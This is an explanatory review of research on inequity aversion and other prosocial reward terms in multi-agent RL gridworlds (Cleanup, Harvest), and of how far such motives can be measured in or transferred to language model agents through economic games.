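# Do prosocial motives engineered into small reinforcement learning agents carry over to language model agents?

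## Small learning agents, language model agents and the dilemmas both play

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. When several programs share an environment but have separate rewards, they often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off. Since 2018 researchers have tried to prevent this in simple grid-based video games by building prosocial motives, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, into the reward itself. Their programs, called small RL agents here, are small neural networks that start untrained and learn a single game.

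More recently, researchers have put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into the same kinds of games. A language model agent reads a description of the situation and replies with an action. It usually has no prosocial reward term, only the dispositions it got from its training or instructions.

### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting (acting selfishly) but all do better if all cooperate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tension between individual and collective rationality. The two broad families are public goods games and commons games. In a public goods game, players give something up to provide a good that everyone shares, and each is tempted to free-ride, enjoying the good without helping to provide it. In a commons game, the resource already exists and overuse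 destroys it, so players cooperate by holding back rather than by contributing. This difference matters a good deal for which motives help.

A small public goods game shows the structure. Five players have $1 each. Each can keep the dollar or put it in a pot, and the bank triples the pot and splits it equally among all five, contributors or not. (This simplifies an example from Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*.) One player's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four contribute:

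| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | $0.60 | $1.20 | $1.80 | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| Payoff from keeping the dollar | $1.00 | $1.60 | $2.20 | $2.80 | $3.40 |

Keeping the dollar is worth 40 cents more in every column. Yet five contributors get $3 each and five keepers get $1.

Plotting the two rows as lines gives a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses these diagrams to decide whether a game with many players is a social dilemma. Players must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection ($3 against $1), and to cooperating while everyone else defects ($3 against 60 cents). They must also have a reason to defect, which can be fear, greed or both. Fear means that defecting pays more when few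 others cooperate, so nobody wants to be the lone contributor, who gets 60 cents instead of $1. Greed means that defecting pays more when most others cooperate, here $3.40 instead of $3.

In the pot game, players can defect out of greed or fear, while other games have only one of these motives. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other hunter will. Reassurance about the other player would solve the Stag Hunt, but it would not reduce greed in games where greed is also a motive.

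### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Small-agent research repeatedly uses two gridworlds, one from each family. In the versions Hughes and colleagues used, five players move around a two-dimensional map. Each player sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and earns one point for every apple it collects.

Cleanup is the public goods game. Apples grow in a field, while waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. On each time step, new waste appears with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40%. Each episode starts with the river just past that point, so nobody earns any reward until somebody cleans. Players clean by firing a beam at the waste. Cleaning brings no direct reward or penalty, but it takes time away from collecting apples.

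In Harvest, the commons game, an apple regrows only if other apples remain within two squares of it. The chance of regrowth per step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. If the number of nearby apples doesn't change, the average wait is 20, 50 or 200 steps respectively, in an episode of 1,000 steps. If players take every apple in a patch, none grow back before the episode ends.

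Both games also let players punish each other with a fining beam, which takes 50 points from the player it hits and 1 point from the player who fired it. A player who fires and misses loses no points.

Later researchers changed these rules, often without changing the names. Harvest began as a game called Commons in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), where the beam removed its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. The game is now usually called Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues used seven players in both games. In the version of Cleanup used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent loses a point each time it fires the cleaning beam, and the penalty beam both fines its target and removes it for 25 steps. Raw scores are therefore comparable mainly within one version of a game.

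Neither game has an explicit "cooperate" action, so researchers have to construct cooperators and defectors before they can draw a Schelling diagram. To do this, Hughes and colleagues blocked some agents from taking apples in sparse areas in Harvest, and removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup. The resulting diagrams showed that both games are social dilemmas.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) reimplemented these and other games to run faster in *SocialJax*. They used agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors. They found greed in Cleanup, where apples grew only if at least three players cleaned. Once enough players clean, another does better in the orchard. They found fear in the open-map version of Harvest. A single defector who takes the last apple in each patch does severe damage, but an agent among full cooperators does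 best by cooperating too. Willis and colleagues instead found that defection in Harvest brought a higher reward however many others cooperated. The two teams used different maps and trained different agents, and a diagram of this kind describes the trained agents as much as the game, so I would not rely heavily on the label "fear" for Harvest.

### How a small agent learns from reward

A small RL agent is a neural network that takes in its view of the grid and puts out a probability for each available action (eight to ten of them in these games). At the start the probabilities are close to random. The agent plays, and the learning algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with a running estimate of what usually follows from that situation. Actions that did better than the estimate become more likely, and actions that did worse become less likely. Over thousands of episodes this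 pushes the network towards a high discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent the rules. It can find out that the river affects the apples only by cleaning for a while and then happening to earn more.

The points an agent gets from the game are its extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to give the agent another motive, and the agent learns from the sum of the two. In the pot game, contributing costs a player 40 cents and gives the other four players $2.40 in total. Suppose the designer adds an intrinsic reward of $w$ for every dollar that goes to someone else. Contributing now raises the player's total reward if $2.40w$ exceeds $0.40$, which happens when $w$ is above one sixth. Above that value,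 training pushes the agent to contribute, even though the game itself hasn't changed. Inequity aversion and social value orientation are more complex terms of the same type. Researchers generally judge whether such a term worked by the collective return, which counts only the extrinsic reward of the whole group, so an agent can't raise the score just by collecting intrinsic reward.

### Why self-interested agents fail

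Without any such term, agents do badly in both games, though not in the same way.

Perolat and colleagues first trained an agent alone in their commons game, and it learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, but a group of independent learners did not. For about the first 900 episodes, the group harvested poorly and apples stayed plentiful. The agents then became good at harvesting and depleted the apples so badly that, at the low point, they collected fewer than half as many as when they had moved at random. Returns recovered from about episode 1,500, due less to restraint than to the time-out beam, which the agents had learned to use to knock one another out of the game, leaving fewer to harvest at any one time. A good collective return is thus weak evidence of a prosocial disposition unless one also looks at how the group achieved it.

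Willis and colleagues tested the effect of group size in Harvest by adding players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing back in every run, while groups of five to seven collapsed. Their explanation is that whoever picks an apple gets the whole benefit, while everyone shares the cost of slower regrowth. A player's share of that cost falls from all of it when playing alone to roughly a seventh in a group of seven.

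In Cleanup, agents that Guo, Shi and colleagues trained on their individual rewards earned an average return of 0, while agents trained on one common reward earned 970. In open-map Harvest, the figures were 67 and 420. Selfishness alone may not explain the zero, because an untrained agent facing a saturated river has to clean for many steps before it sees any apples. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with agents that already knew how to clean. Three of their seven self-interested players then cleaned at the start of an episode, left for the orchard once apples appeared, and came back only after apples had stopped growing. The group therefore provided too little of the public good rather than none, which is closer to what the theory of free-riding predicts.

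Hughes and colleagues attribute the trouble to two problems. The first is collective action. The agents have to arrive at good behaviour together, while each is learning and so changing the environment the others face. The second is temporal credit assignment, which means connecting an action with a consequence that comes much later. An agent gets a reward as soon as it eats an apple, but the bare patch reduces rewards hundreds of steps later.

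Giving every agent the group's total reward helps, but it obscures how an agent's own actions affect its reward, and it lets an agent that does little benefit from the others' work. In Cleanup, Guo, Shi and colleagues got a return of 1,780 when each agent weighted a co-player's points half as much as its own, compared with 970 from full sharing. Increasing the weight on others' rewards therefore doesn't always improve results, so the weight should be tuned.

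### How a language model agent differs

The small agents start with no prior knowledge. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that language models have extensive prior knowledge from human text and human-like social norms from the training that follows. A model has been trained on text about rivers, overfishing and fair shares before it plays its first grid game.

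A language model agent also plays differently. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which extends Cleanup and Harvest for language models, the software sends the model two pieces of text at every step. A fixed prompt explains the rules and the reply format. A second message, rebuilt each time, contains the agent's 11-by-11 view, the actions open to it, its recent steps, what it has seen the other agents do, and its own notes. The model replies with one action in a structured format and at most one edit to the notes. If the reply is invalid, the agent stands still for that step.

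The language model's weights do not change during play. After each trial of up to 400 steps, the model rewrites its notes into a short list of lessons, which it carries into the next trial along with summaries and a record of what it has found out about the rules. An agent gets five trials and so makes at most 2,000 decisions, whereas Willis and colleagues trained their small agents for 18 million steps at each stage. Any disposition a language model shows in so short a run is therefore mostly one it had before the first trial.

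Language model agents are not always given all the rules. Guo, Fang and colleagues deliberately hide some in their version of Cleanup, so agents must work out which pairs of tools remove which waste. There are more than 57 million possible rule sets. One reason to use unfamiliar rules is that a model may recognise a famous game, which is why Piche and colleagues removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" from their prompts and relabelled the two choices A and B. The model's weights are not always fixed either. Researchers can fine-tune it on the game's rewards, and it then learns by much the same process as a small agent, but from a very different starting point.

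The designer of a small agent knows its motive because they wrote it down as a number, but researchers have to infer a language model's motive from its choices.

### Three senses of "carry over"

Whether a prosocial motive carries over from small agents to language models is at least three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

The reward formula might carry over through fine-tuning, in which researchers train a language model on the kind of intrinsic reward used for small agents. *MoralReason* (2025) took a similar approach, using reinforcement learning to shift a model's choices towards utilitarian ethics. The model scored 0.964 on dilemmas unlike those in training, an increase of 0.757. But the training targeted agreement with an ethical theory rather than how points are distributed among players, so the result supports the general method more than any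 particular formula.

The disposition might carry over if researchers describe it in the language model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) does this in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to stop and claim the larger share or to pass and let the pot grow. Small agents are instead trained towards a target disposition over millions of steps, and instructions in a prompt may not have a similar effect.

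The patterns seen in small agents might also appear in language models without anyone engineering them in. Small agents that learn from their own payoffs free-ride, and large groups of them exhaust a commons. Guilt (a penalty for earning more than others) helps most in Cleanup, and envy (a penalty for earning less) helps most in Harvest. To test whether the results for guilt and envy carry over, researchers first need to know how much of each a language model's behaviour displays. *LLM economicus?* (2024) and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) both estimate this from bargaining games and find less envy than in people.

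Evidence on each sense comes from different experiments:

| What might carry over | Sections that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The reward formula | Empathy-style training in small agents and in language models; Fine-tuning language models on explicit prosocial rewards |
| The disposition, as a prompt | Social value orientation written into a language model's prompt |
| The regularities | Inequity aversion measured in language models; Language models in written public goods and commons games; Language models playing Cleanup and Harvest; Training language models on their own payoffs |
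| The small-agent results to compare against | Inequity aversion as a reward in Cleanup and Harvest; Social value orientation as a reward in gridworlds |

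## Inequity aversion as a reward in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues took the motive for their agents from economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they come out behind or ahead. Player $i$ in a group of $N$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the player's own payoff. $B_i$ measures how far the player is behind those who earned more, and $A_i$ how far it is ahead of those who earned less, each averaged over all the other players:

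$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\max(0,\,r_j-r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\max(0,\,r_i-r_j).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of envy and $\beta$ the strength of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ in most people, though the evidence for that is mixed.

The pot game from the previous section shows what the two terms do. A player who keeps the dollar always ends up $1 ahead of each contributor. Suppose $k$ of the other four players contribute. Keeping the dollar gains the player 40 cents but now costs $\beta k/4$ in guilt, while contributing costs $\alpha(4-k)/4$ in envy of those who kept theirs. Contributing is therefore better only if

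$$\beta\,\frac{k}{4} - \alpha\,\frac{4-k}{4} > 0.40.$$

If everyone else contributes, any guilt weight above 0.4 is enough to make contributing worthwhile. If only one other player contributes, the weight has to exceed 1.6, and if nobody does, no weight is large enough. Envy makes contributing less attractive whenever anyone else keeps their dollar. It could help only if players could act on the people ahead of them, as they can with the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest.

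### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that each player gets one payoff and that all the payoffs arrive together. In a gridworld they don't. Suppose two agents each eat an apple every ten steps, five steps apart. They are equally well off, but a comparison made step by step would find inequality every time either of them ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time. Agent $j$'s smoothed reward is

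$$e_j(t) = \gamma\lambda\, e_j(t-1) + r_j(t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a second number that controls how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

$$u_i(t) = r_i(t) - \alpha_i B_i(t) - \beta_i A_i(t),$$

where $B_i(t)$ and $A_i(t)$ are the same two averages, calculated from the smoothed rewards instead of the payoffs.

The agent's own points count in full as soon as it earns them, and only the comparison with other players uses smoothed rewards. Each agent also observes every player's smoothed reward at every step, which is more than people usually know about one another.

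*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, smoothed rewards in the same way and multiplied the old total by 0.975 at each step. At that rate, an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. An agent that eats an apple every four steps has a smoothed reward of about 10, compared with about 2 for one that eats every twenty steps.

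Take five agents with smoothed rewards of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$:

| Agent | Smoothed reward | Loss to guilt | Loss to envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 0.05 × (8+8+8+8)/4 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Each of the others | 2 | 0 | 5 × 8/4 = 10 |

The agents lose these amounts on every step while the gap lasts. A leader that eats an apple every four steps earns 0.25 points a step, so even with a small guilt weight, it loses more to guilt than it earns from apples.

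The envy penalty is much larger, and fining the leader reduces it at once. A fine takes 50 points from the leader and 1 from the agent that fires, leaving them at −40 and 1. The agent that fired is now behind only the other three, by 1 point each, so its envy penalty falls from 10 to 3.75. It has given up 1 point to reduce its penalty by 6.25 on a single step. At Wang and colleagues' rate of fading, the leader would take about 70 steps to catch up with the others if it went on eating at the same pace.

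Hughes and colleagues also checked that the terms produce recognisable guilt and envy in three small games modelled on laboratory experiments. Two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the left agent starts with all the apples and can send whatever it hasn't eaten to the other room. In another, it starts with twice as many as its neighbour and can add apples to the other room without giving up any of its own. Guilty agents pressed the button in both games far more than selfish ones did, even when they lost apples by doing so. In the third game, the poorer agent can destroy the richer one's remaining apples, and envious agents did so although they gained none.

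### What guilt and envy did in each game

The main experiments used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) to train groups of five agents, with each agent learning from 24 copies of the game at once.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into a pattern in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than selfish agents did. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the clear signal that guilt gives in this game. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat, and agents quickly learn this by trial and error. Envy didn't help, because an envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive.

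Guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation required everyone in the population to be guilty. This fits the arithmetic of the pot game, where the guilt weight a player needs rises steeply as fewer of the others contribute. It also fits the fact that guilt gives an agent no reason to do anything about a free-rider who is ahead of it.

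Guilty agents are easy to exploit, which raises the question of how guilt could persist in a population. Wang and colleagues studied this by evolving the intrinsic reward, represented as a very small neural network, instead of setting the weights by hand. Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism won't emerge if each agent has its own reward network, selection follows individual success and agents meet at random. So in one version of the experiment, all five players in an episode shared a reward network, and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total. The networks that controlled the agents' actions still competed on individual earnings. This arrangement resolved the dilemmas without hand-set weights, but only because selection on the reward network depended on the group's total earnings, regardless of which players earned them.

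In Harvest the results were reversed. A single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples, by fining agents that overharvested. Each fine takes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, so the number of apples eaten rose much more than the collective return. Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" and compare it with laboratory games in which people also spend heavily on punishing one another.

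Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where an agent's lead at a given moment depends a lot on which apples happen to be nearby. An agent may be ahead because it stripped a patch or because it is harvesting a dense one sustainably, and it receives the same guilt penalty in both cases.

### The delay experiment and the short-term payoff lines

The guilt and envy terms change both the total reward for defecting and how soon the penalty arrives, and either change could explain why they help. To test the effect of timing, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward from guilt in Cleanup, where they measured collective return, and from envy in Harvest, where they measured apples eaten. The delay removed the benefit in both games.

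A delayed penalty adds up to much the same total, so if the terms worked only by making defection less profitable overall, a delay should have done less harm. The result instead supports what Hughes and colleagues call an "early warning system". An agent that strips a patch in Harvest immediately earns more than the others, long before the lost apples reduce its own reward. The guilt term lowers its reward within a few steps, or an envious neighbour fines it, so the algorithm only has to link the action to a penalty that follows soon after.

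They also give a theoretical argument based on a Schelling diagram. In a large group where a share $s$ of the agents cooperate, a cooperator earns $c$ over a short stretch of play and a defector earns more, $d$, because the damage from defecting hasn't happened yet. Neither payoff depends on $s$, so both lines are flat and the defector's is always higher. An agent that learns only from the short term will therefore drift towards defection.

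Now add guilt. Cooperators are ahead of nobody, so their line stays at $c$. A defector is ahead of the group's average by $(d-c)s$, and its payoff becomes

$$d - \beta(d-c)s.$$

This line slopes downwards as cooperators become more common, and it falls below $c$ once $s$ exceeds $1/\beta$. With a weight of 2, for example, cooperating is better even in the short term once more than half the group cooperates. Hughes and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, which acts roughly like a weight of 2 because it multiplies smoothed rewards. At a fading rate of 0.975, these are about 40 times an agent's average reward per step.

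Envy by itself only lowers the cooperators' line. It helps if envious agents fine others and if the fines fall mainly on defectors. Both lines then drop by an amount that grows with the share of defectors, and the defectors' line drops faster:

$$\text{cooperator: } c - a_C(d-c)(1-s), \qquad \text{defector: } d - a_D(d-c)(1-s),$$

with $a_D$ larger than $a_C$. Cooperating pays more as long as $(a_D-a_C)(1-s)$ is greater than 1. If the difference between the two numbers is 2, agents gain by switching to cooperation until half the group cooperates, and the group settles there.

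Guilt can maintain cooperation that is already common, while fines can start it when almost everyone defects. In Cleanup, agents learn to clean early, so there is some cooperation for guilt to maintain. In Harvest, they first learn to eat as fast as they can, so an envious agent has plenty of defectors to fine.

The argument is a sketch. It implies that everyone will cooperate once guilt passes its threshold, but the trained groups stopped at two cleaners out of five. The argument for envy also assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the easiest way to avoid an agent that guards a patch may be to leave the patch alone, which is also cooperative. Second, agents that fine others have reason not to fine each other, since they risk retaliation.

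### Later tests of guilt in Cleanup

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) rebuilt the same inequity-averse agent with a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In five-player Cleanup, it again did much better than selfish agents. Groups collected 964 apples per episode, compared with 248 for selfish agents, and the poorest agent's return rose from 5 to 96. Agents rewarded for the others' average earnings collected even more apples (1,530), but their poorest member earned nothing, so guilt led to a fairer split with lower output.

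The guilt weight had to be low, however. With a high weight, the agents stopped eating, and the groups harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. An agent can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which helps the others catch up, but it can also do so without helping anyone, by not eating.

Mohamed and colleagues attributed this to the formula counting only past earnings, a limit that Hughes and colleagues had already pointed out. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they tried a remedy. Their new agents estimated the others' rewards from behaviour instead of seeing them, and also took into account what each agent could expect to earn next. These groups collected 1,353 apples, shared the cleaning almost equally and left the poorest agent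 with 252.

The forecast worked only when agents could see the whole map. With the 15-by-15 window that Hughes and colleagues used, agents that knew the others' true rewards collected 573 apples without the forecast and none with it. With the forecast, each agent judged the others' prospects from views of the map that it hadn't learned to evaluate, so it reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

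Group size also mattered. Inequity-averse groups of seven collected 345 apples on average, only slightly more than the 313 collected by selfish groups, and the results varied widely between runs.

Guilt also had less effect in pairs of agents. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained ten pairs of inequity-averse agents in standard Cleanup. Both agents cleaned in three pairs, while the other seven split into a cleaner and a free-rider, as did all ten selfish pairs. Inequity aversion made earnings more equal mainly because the free-rider left some apples for its partner, and the pair did little extra cleaning.

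An earlier test had a similar result. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave pairs of agents on small Cleanup maps a guilt weight of 0.05 and no envy. These agents learned to earn rewards but then competed for the apples, and they collected far fewer than pairs in which each agent could learn to reward the other. In those pairs, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other ate most of the apples and rewarded the first for continuing to clean.

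Across these experiments, guilt reduces inequality in earnings more reliably than it gets agents to clean the river. Whether the river gets cleaned depends on the weight on guilt, the size of the group and whether cleaning is the easiest way for an agent to stop earning more than the others.

### Later tests of envy in Harvest

The finding that envy protects a commons has held up less well. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, with seven players and the same fines, selfish agents earned a collective return of 211, while inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935. Only fines can push the return below zero, and a loss of that size requires about 38 hits per episode if nobody eats an apple, and more if anyone does. The average has a margin of error of about 4,600 points either way, so the damage differed greatly from run to run.

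Such a fight could start in the worked example. After the fine, the former leader is at −40, about 42 points behind the average of the other four. If its envy weight is also 5, it now loses about 209 points per step to envy, and it can reduce that loss by firing back. Hughes and colleagues expected the fear of retaliation to keep envious agents from fining each other. If every agent is envious, retaliation may instead spread the fines to the whole group.

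Wei and colleagues found that inequity-averse pairs earned less than selfish pairs in Harvest (0.43 versus 0.49 points per step) and had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of the episode. Earnings were already close to equal under every method they tried. Two agents that deplete the apples at the same rate earn the same amount, so neither guilt nor envy gives them a reason to slow down. Inequity aversion can prevent overuse of a commons only if some agents overuse it more than others.

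Inequality can also arise without defection. Hughes and colleagues warned that their method would need care in games where players' outcomes differ by design, and *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case. Ten agents played a version of Harvest where the beam temporarily removes its target. Half the agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners took the apples. The formula penalises low earners for falling behind even when everyone harvests with equal restraint.

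Their solution was to rescale each agent's smoothed reward between the lowest and highest values it had reached so far in the episode. They also let the weights differ between agents and had agents share what they knew about others' rewards with those in view. With these changes, both types harvested again and fired at each other less. When the two halves of the group differed in beam width instead of reward, ordinary inequity aversion still gave higher returns and less conflict than selfish learning, although it widened the gap between the two types.

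These teams used different learning algorithms, and in the commons game the algorithm alone can change the outcome. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained selfish agents in a version of the game with a time-out beam. Agents trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), which Demir and colleagues also used, first exhausted the apples and later recovered, as Perolat and colleagues' agents had. Agents trained with PPO never recovered, however long they trained and whatever settings the researchers tried.

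Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data each algorithm learns from. PPO uses only recent play, so it has no examples of anything better once every agent is greedy. DQN stores older experience, so it can keep learning from play before the collapse.

They didn't test guilt or envy, so their result doesn't explain why envy failed under PPO. It does mean that selfish agents are a different baseline under each algorithm, so "better than selfish" doesn't mean the same thing in every experiment. Mohamed and colleagues also changed the number of players and let each player see the whole map. To find out whether the algorithm caused the collapse, someone would have to train the same envious agents on the same map with several algorithms.

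## Inequity aversion measured in language models

Researchers often estimate a language model's guilt and envy weights from its choices in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of a pot to a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts, and if it rejects, both get nothing. A responder without envy takes any positive offer, so rejections are evidence of envy. Generous offers are weaker evidence of guilt, because a proposer may also make them to avoid rejection.

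People differ widely on both weights. In Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, which *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) reproduces, 30% of people have neither motive and 10% have an envy weight of 4. These estimates imply average weights of about 0.85 for envy and 0.32 for guilt.

### From an acceptance threshold to an envy weight

Suppose the pot is $10 and a model usually accepts $3 but rejects $2. Accepting $3 leaves it $4 behind the proposer, so the Fehr-Schmidt formula values the offer at $3 - 4\alpha$. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, a value of 0. The model accepts, so $\alpha$ can't be above 0.75. Accepting $2 would leave it $6 behind, a value of $2 - 6\alpha$. The model rejects that offer, so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.33.

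Researchers usually simplify this by treating the lowest accepted offer $s$ as the point of indifference. For a pot of $P$,

$$\alpha = \frac{s}{P-2s}.$$

This gives 0.75 in the example. A threshold of $1 would give 0.125, and a threshold of $4 would give 2. No finite weight fits a responder that rejects every offer below half.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo applied this method to nine models from 2023 and early 2024. Six could reliably work out what each player would receive. The researchers presented each offer to these six models 100 times, with pots of $2 to $10, and measured envy from the smallest offer that a model accepted more than half the time. Five models showed less envy than people. The sixth, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer.

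*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports an envy weight of 0.454 for Google's Gemma-7B, which is also below the human average. That figure is probably too high. When offers come in whole dollars, even a model with no envy has a threshold of $1, which the formula turns into a weight of 0.5 in a $4 pot and 0.125 in a $10 pot. A responder with a true weight of 0.454 would reject offers below about $2.40 in a $10 pot, but Gemma accepted almost any positive offer.

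A model's rejection threshold is evidence of envy only if it depends on the payoffs, rather than on a remembered fact about how people play. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this on twelve open-weight models. Each model responded to a fixed series of offers from a pot of 100 points, first under the usual rules and then under a rule that gave it 40 points for rejecting. Under the second rule, a model that responds to the payoffs should reject most offers below 40.

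Only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, set its threshold at 40. Two others raised theirs part of the way to 40. Qwen2.5-14B started with a threshold of 33, which corresponds to a human-like envy weight of 0.97, but its threshold fell to 10 once rejecting an offer earned points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, including an offer of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Strong guilt might explain that choice, because rejecting would have put it ahead of the proposer, but the same model offered only 22% of the pot when it was the proposer. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better.

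### Why offers are poor evidence of guilt

*LLM economicus?* also reports that models have more guilt than people. But it calculates guilt backwards, as 1 minus the share of the pot that the proposer offers, so a proposer that keeps everything gets the highest guilt weight, 1. The team that tested Gemma probably used the same formula. They reported a guilt weight of 0.542, which the formula gives for an average offer of 45.8%, and Gemma offered close to that, 46% to 48%, when the prompt gave the players genders.

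The formula does work for a different choice. Suppose a player can either take the whole pot $P$, leaving the other with nothing, or have both players receive $x$. The player is indifferent when $P - \beta P = x$, so $\beta = 1 - x/P$. A player that would accept a small $x$ to avoid being ahead therefore has a high $\beta$, meaning strong guilt. Here $x$ is the amount both players receive, not the amount a proposer offers in the ultimatum game.

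The problem is obvious in newer models. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), average offers from six models ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%, while the human average was put at slightly more than 40%. The table applies the formula to some figures from *LLM economicus?* and some from this paper.

| Proposer | Average offer | "Guilt" by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.92 |
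| People | about 40% | about 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 0.32 |

By this measure, the model that made the lowest offers has the highest guilt weight of any model in the 2024 experiment, and people have a higher one still. The researchers reported a gap between models and people because they compared the models' weights with human weights that Fehr and Schmidt had estimated differently. The raw offers show only that the older models were somewhat more generous than people.

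Even with a correct formula, a study would have to separate guilt from fear of rejection. The dictator game does this by removing the other player's right to refuse. Each dollar a dictator gives away narrows the gap between the two players by $2, so the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that a dictator gives nothing if its guilt weight is below 0.5 and half if it is above. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* reports that 20% of subjects gave nothing as dictators but offered half in the ultimatum game, so guilt can't explain their seemingly fair offers.

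In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found that five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so at least part of their ultimatum offers was probably strategic.

Guilt also can't explain offers above half, which leave the proposer with less than the other player. A single model's offers can also vary widely with the framing. In Araujo and Uhlig's fitted results for a $10 pot, Llama 3.3 70B offered almost everything when it played for itself against another AI, but suggested offering about 10% when it advised a person playing against an AI.

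### Fits to newer models

The best evidence for strong guilt comes from dictator games. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models from several developers and found that most split the money almost evenly, even though the other player could not punish them. The paper's Fehr-Schmidt estimates, which allow for random variation in the choices, show more inequality aversion than is typical of people.

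Simply disguising the social side of the task, for example by presenting it as a currency exchange, made the models keep more for themselves. The models also sometimes referred to known results from economics in their written reasoning, so part of their apparent fairness may be recall of how people behave in these experiments.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated the preferences of three more recent models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. It used fifteen sets of one-shot choices, such as dividing money or giving to environmental causes, and, separately, three social dilemmas of up to five rounds. In the dilemmas, each model played against a partner whose script it knew. The estimated weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. The method can detect a larger weight, because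 the estimate rose almost to its maximum when a prompt told the models to value only equality.

These results look like a contradiction of Cook and colleagues, but Abels and colleagues used a different formula. Leaving out its environmental term and rescaling, a player values

$$(1-a)X + aY - q\,|X-Y|,$$

where $X$ is its own payoff, $Y$ is its partner's, $a$ measures altruism and $q$ is a dislike of any gap. When the player is ahead, its partner's payoff has a weight of $a+q$. When it is behind, that weight is $a-q$. Matching these to the Fehr-Schmidt formula gives

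$$\beta = a+q, \qquad \alpha = q-a.$$

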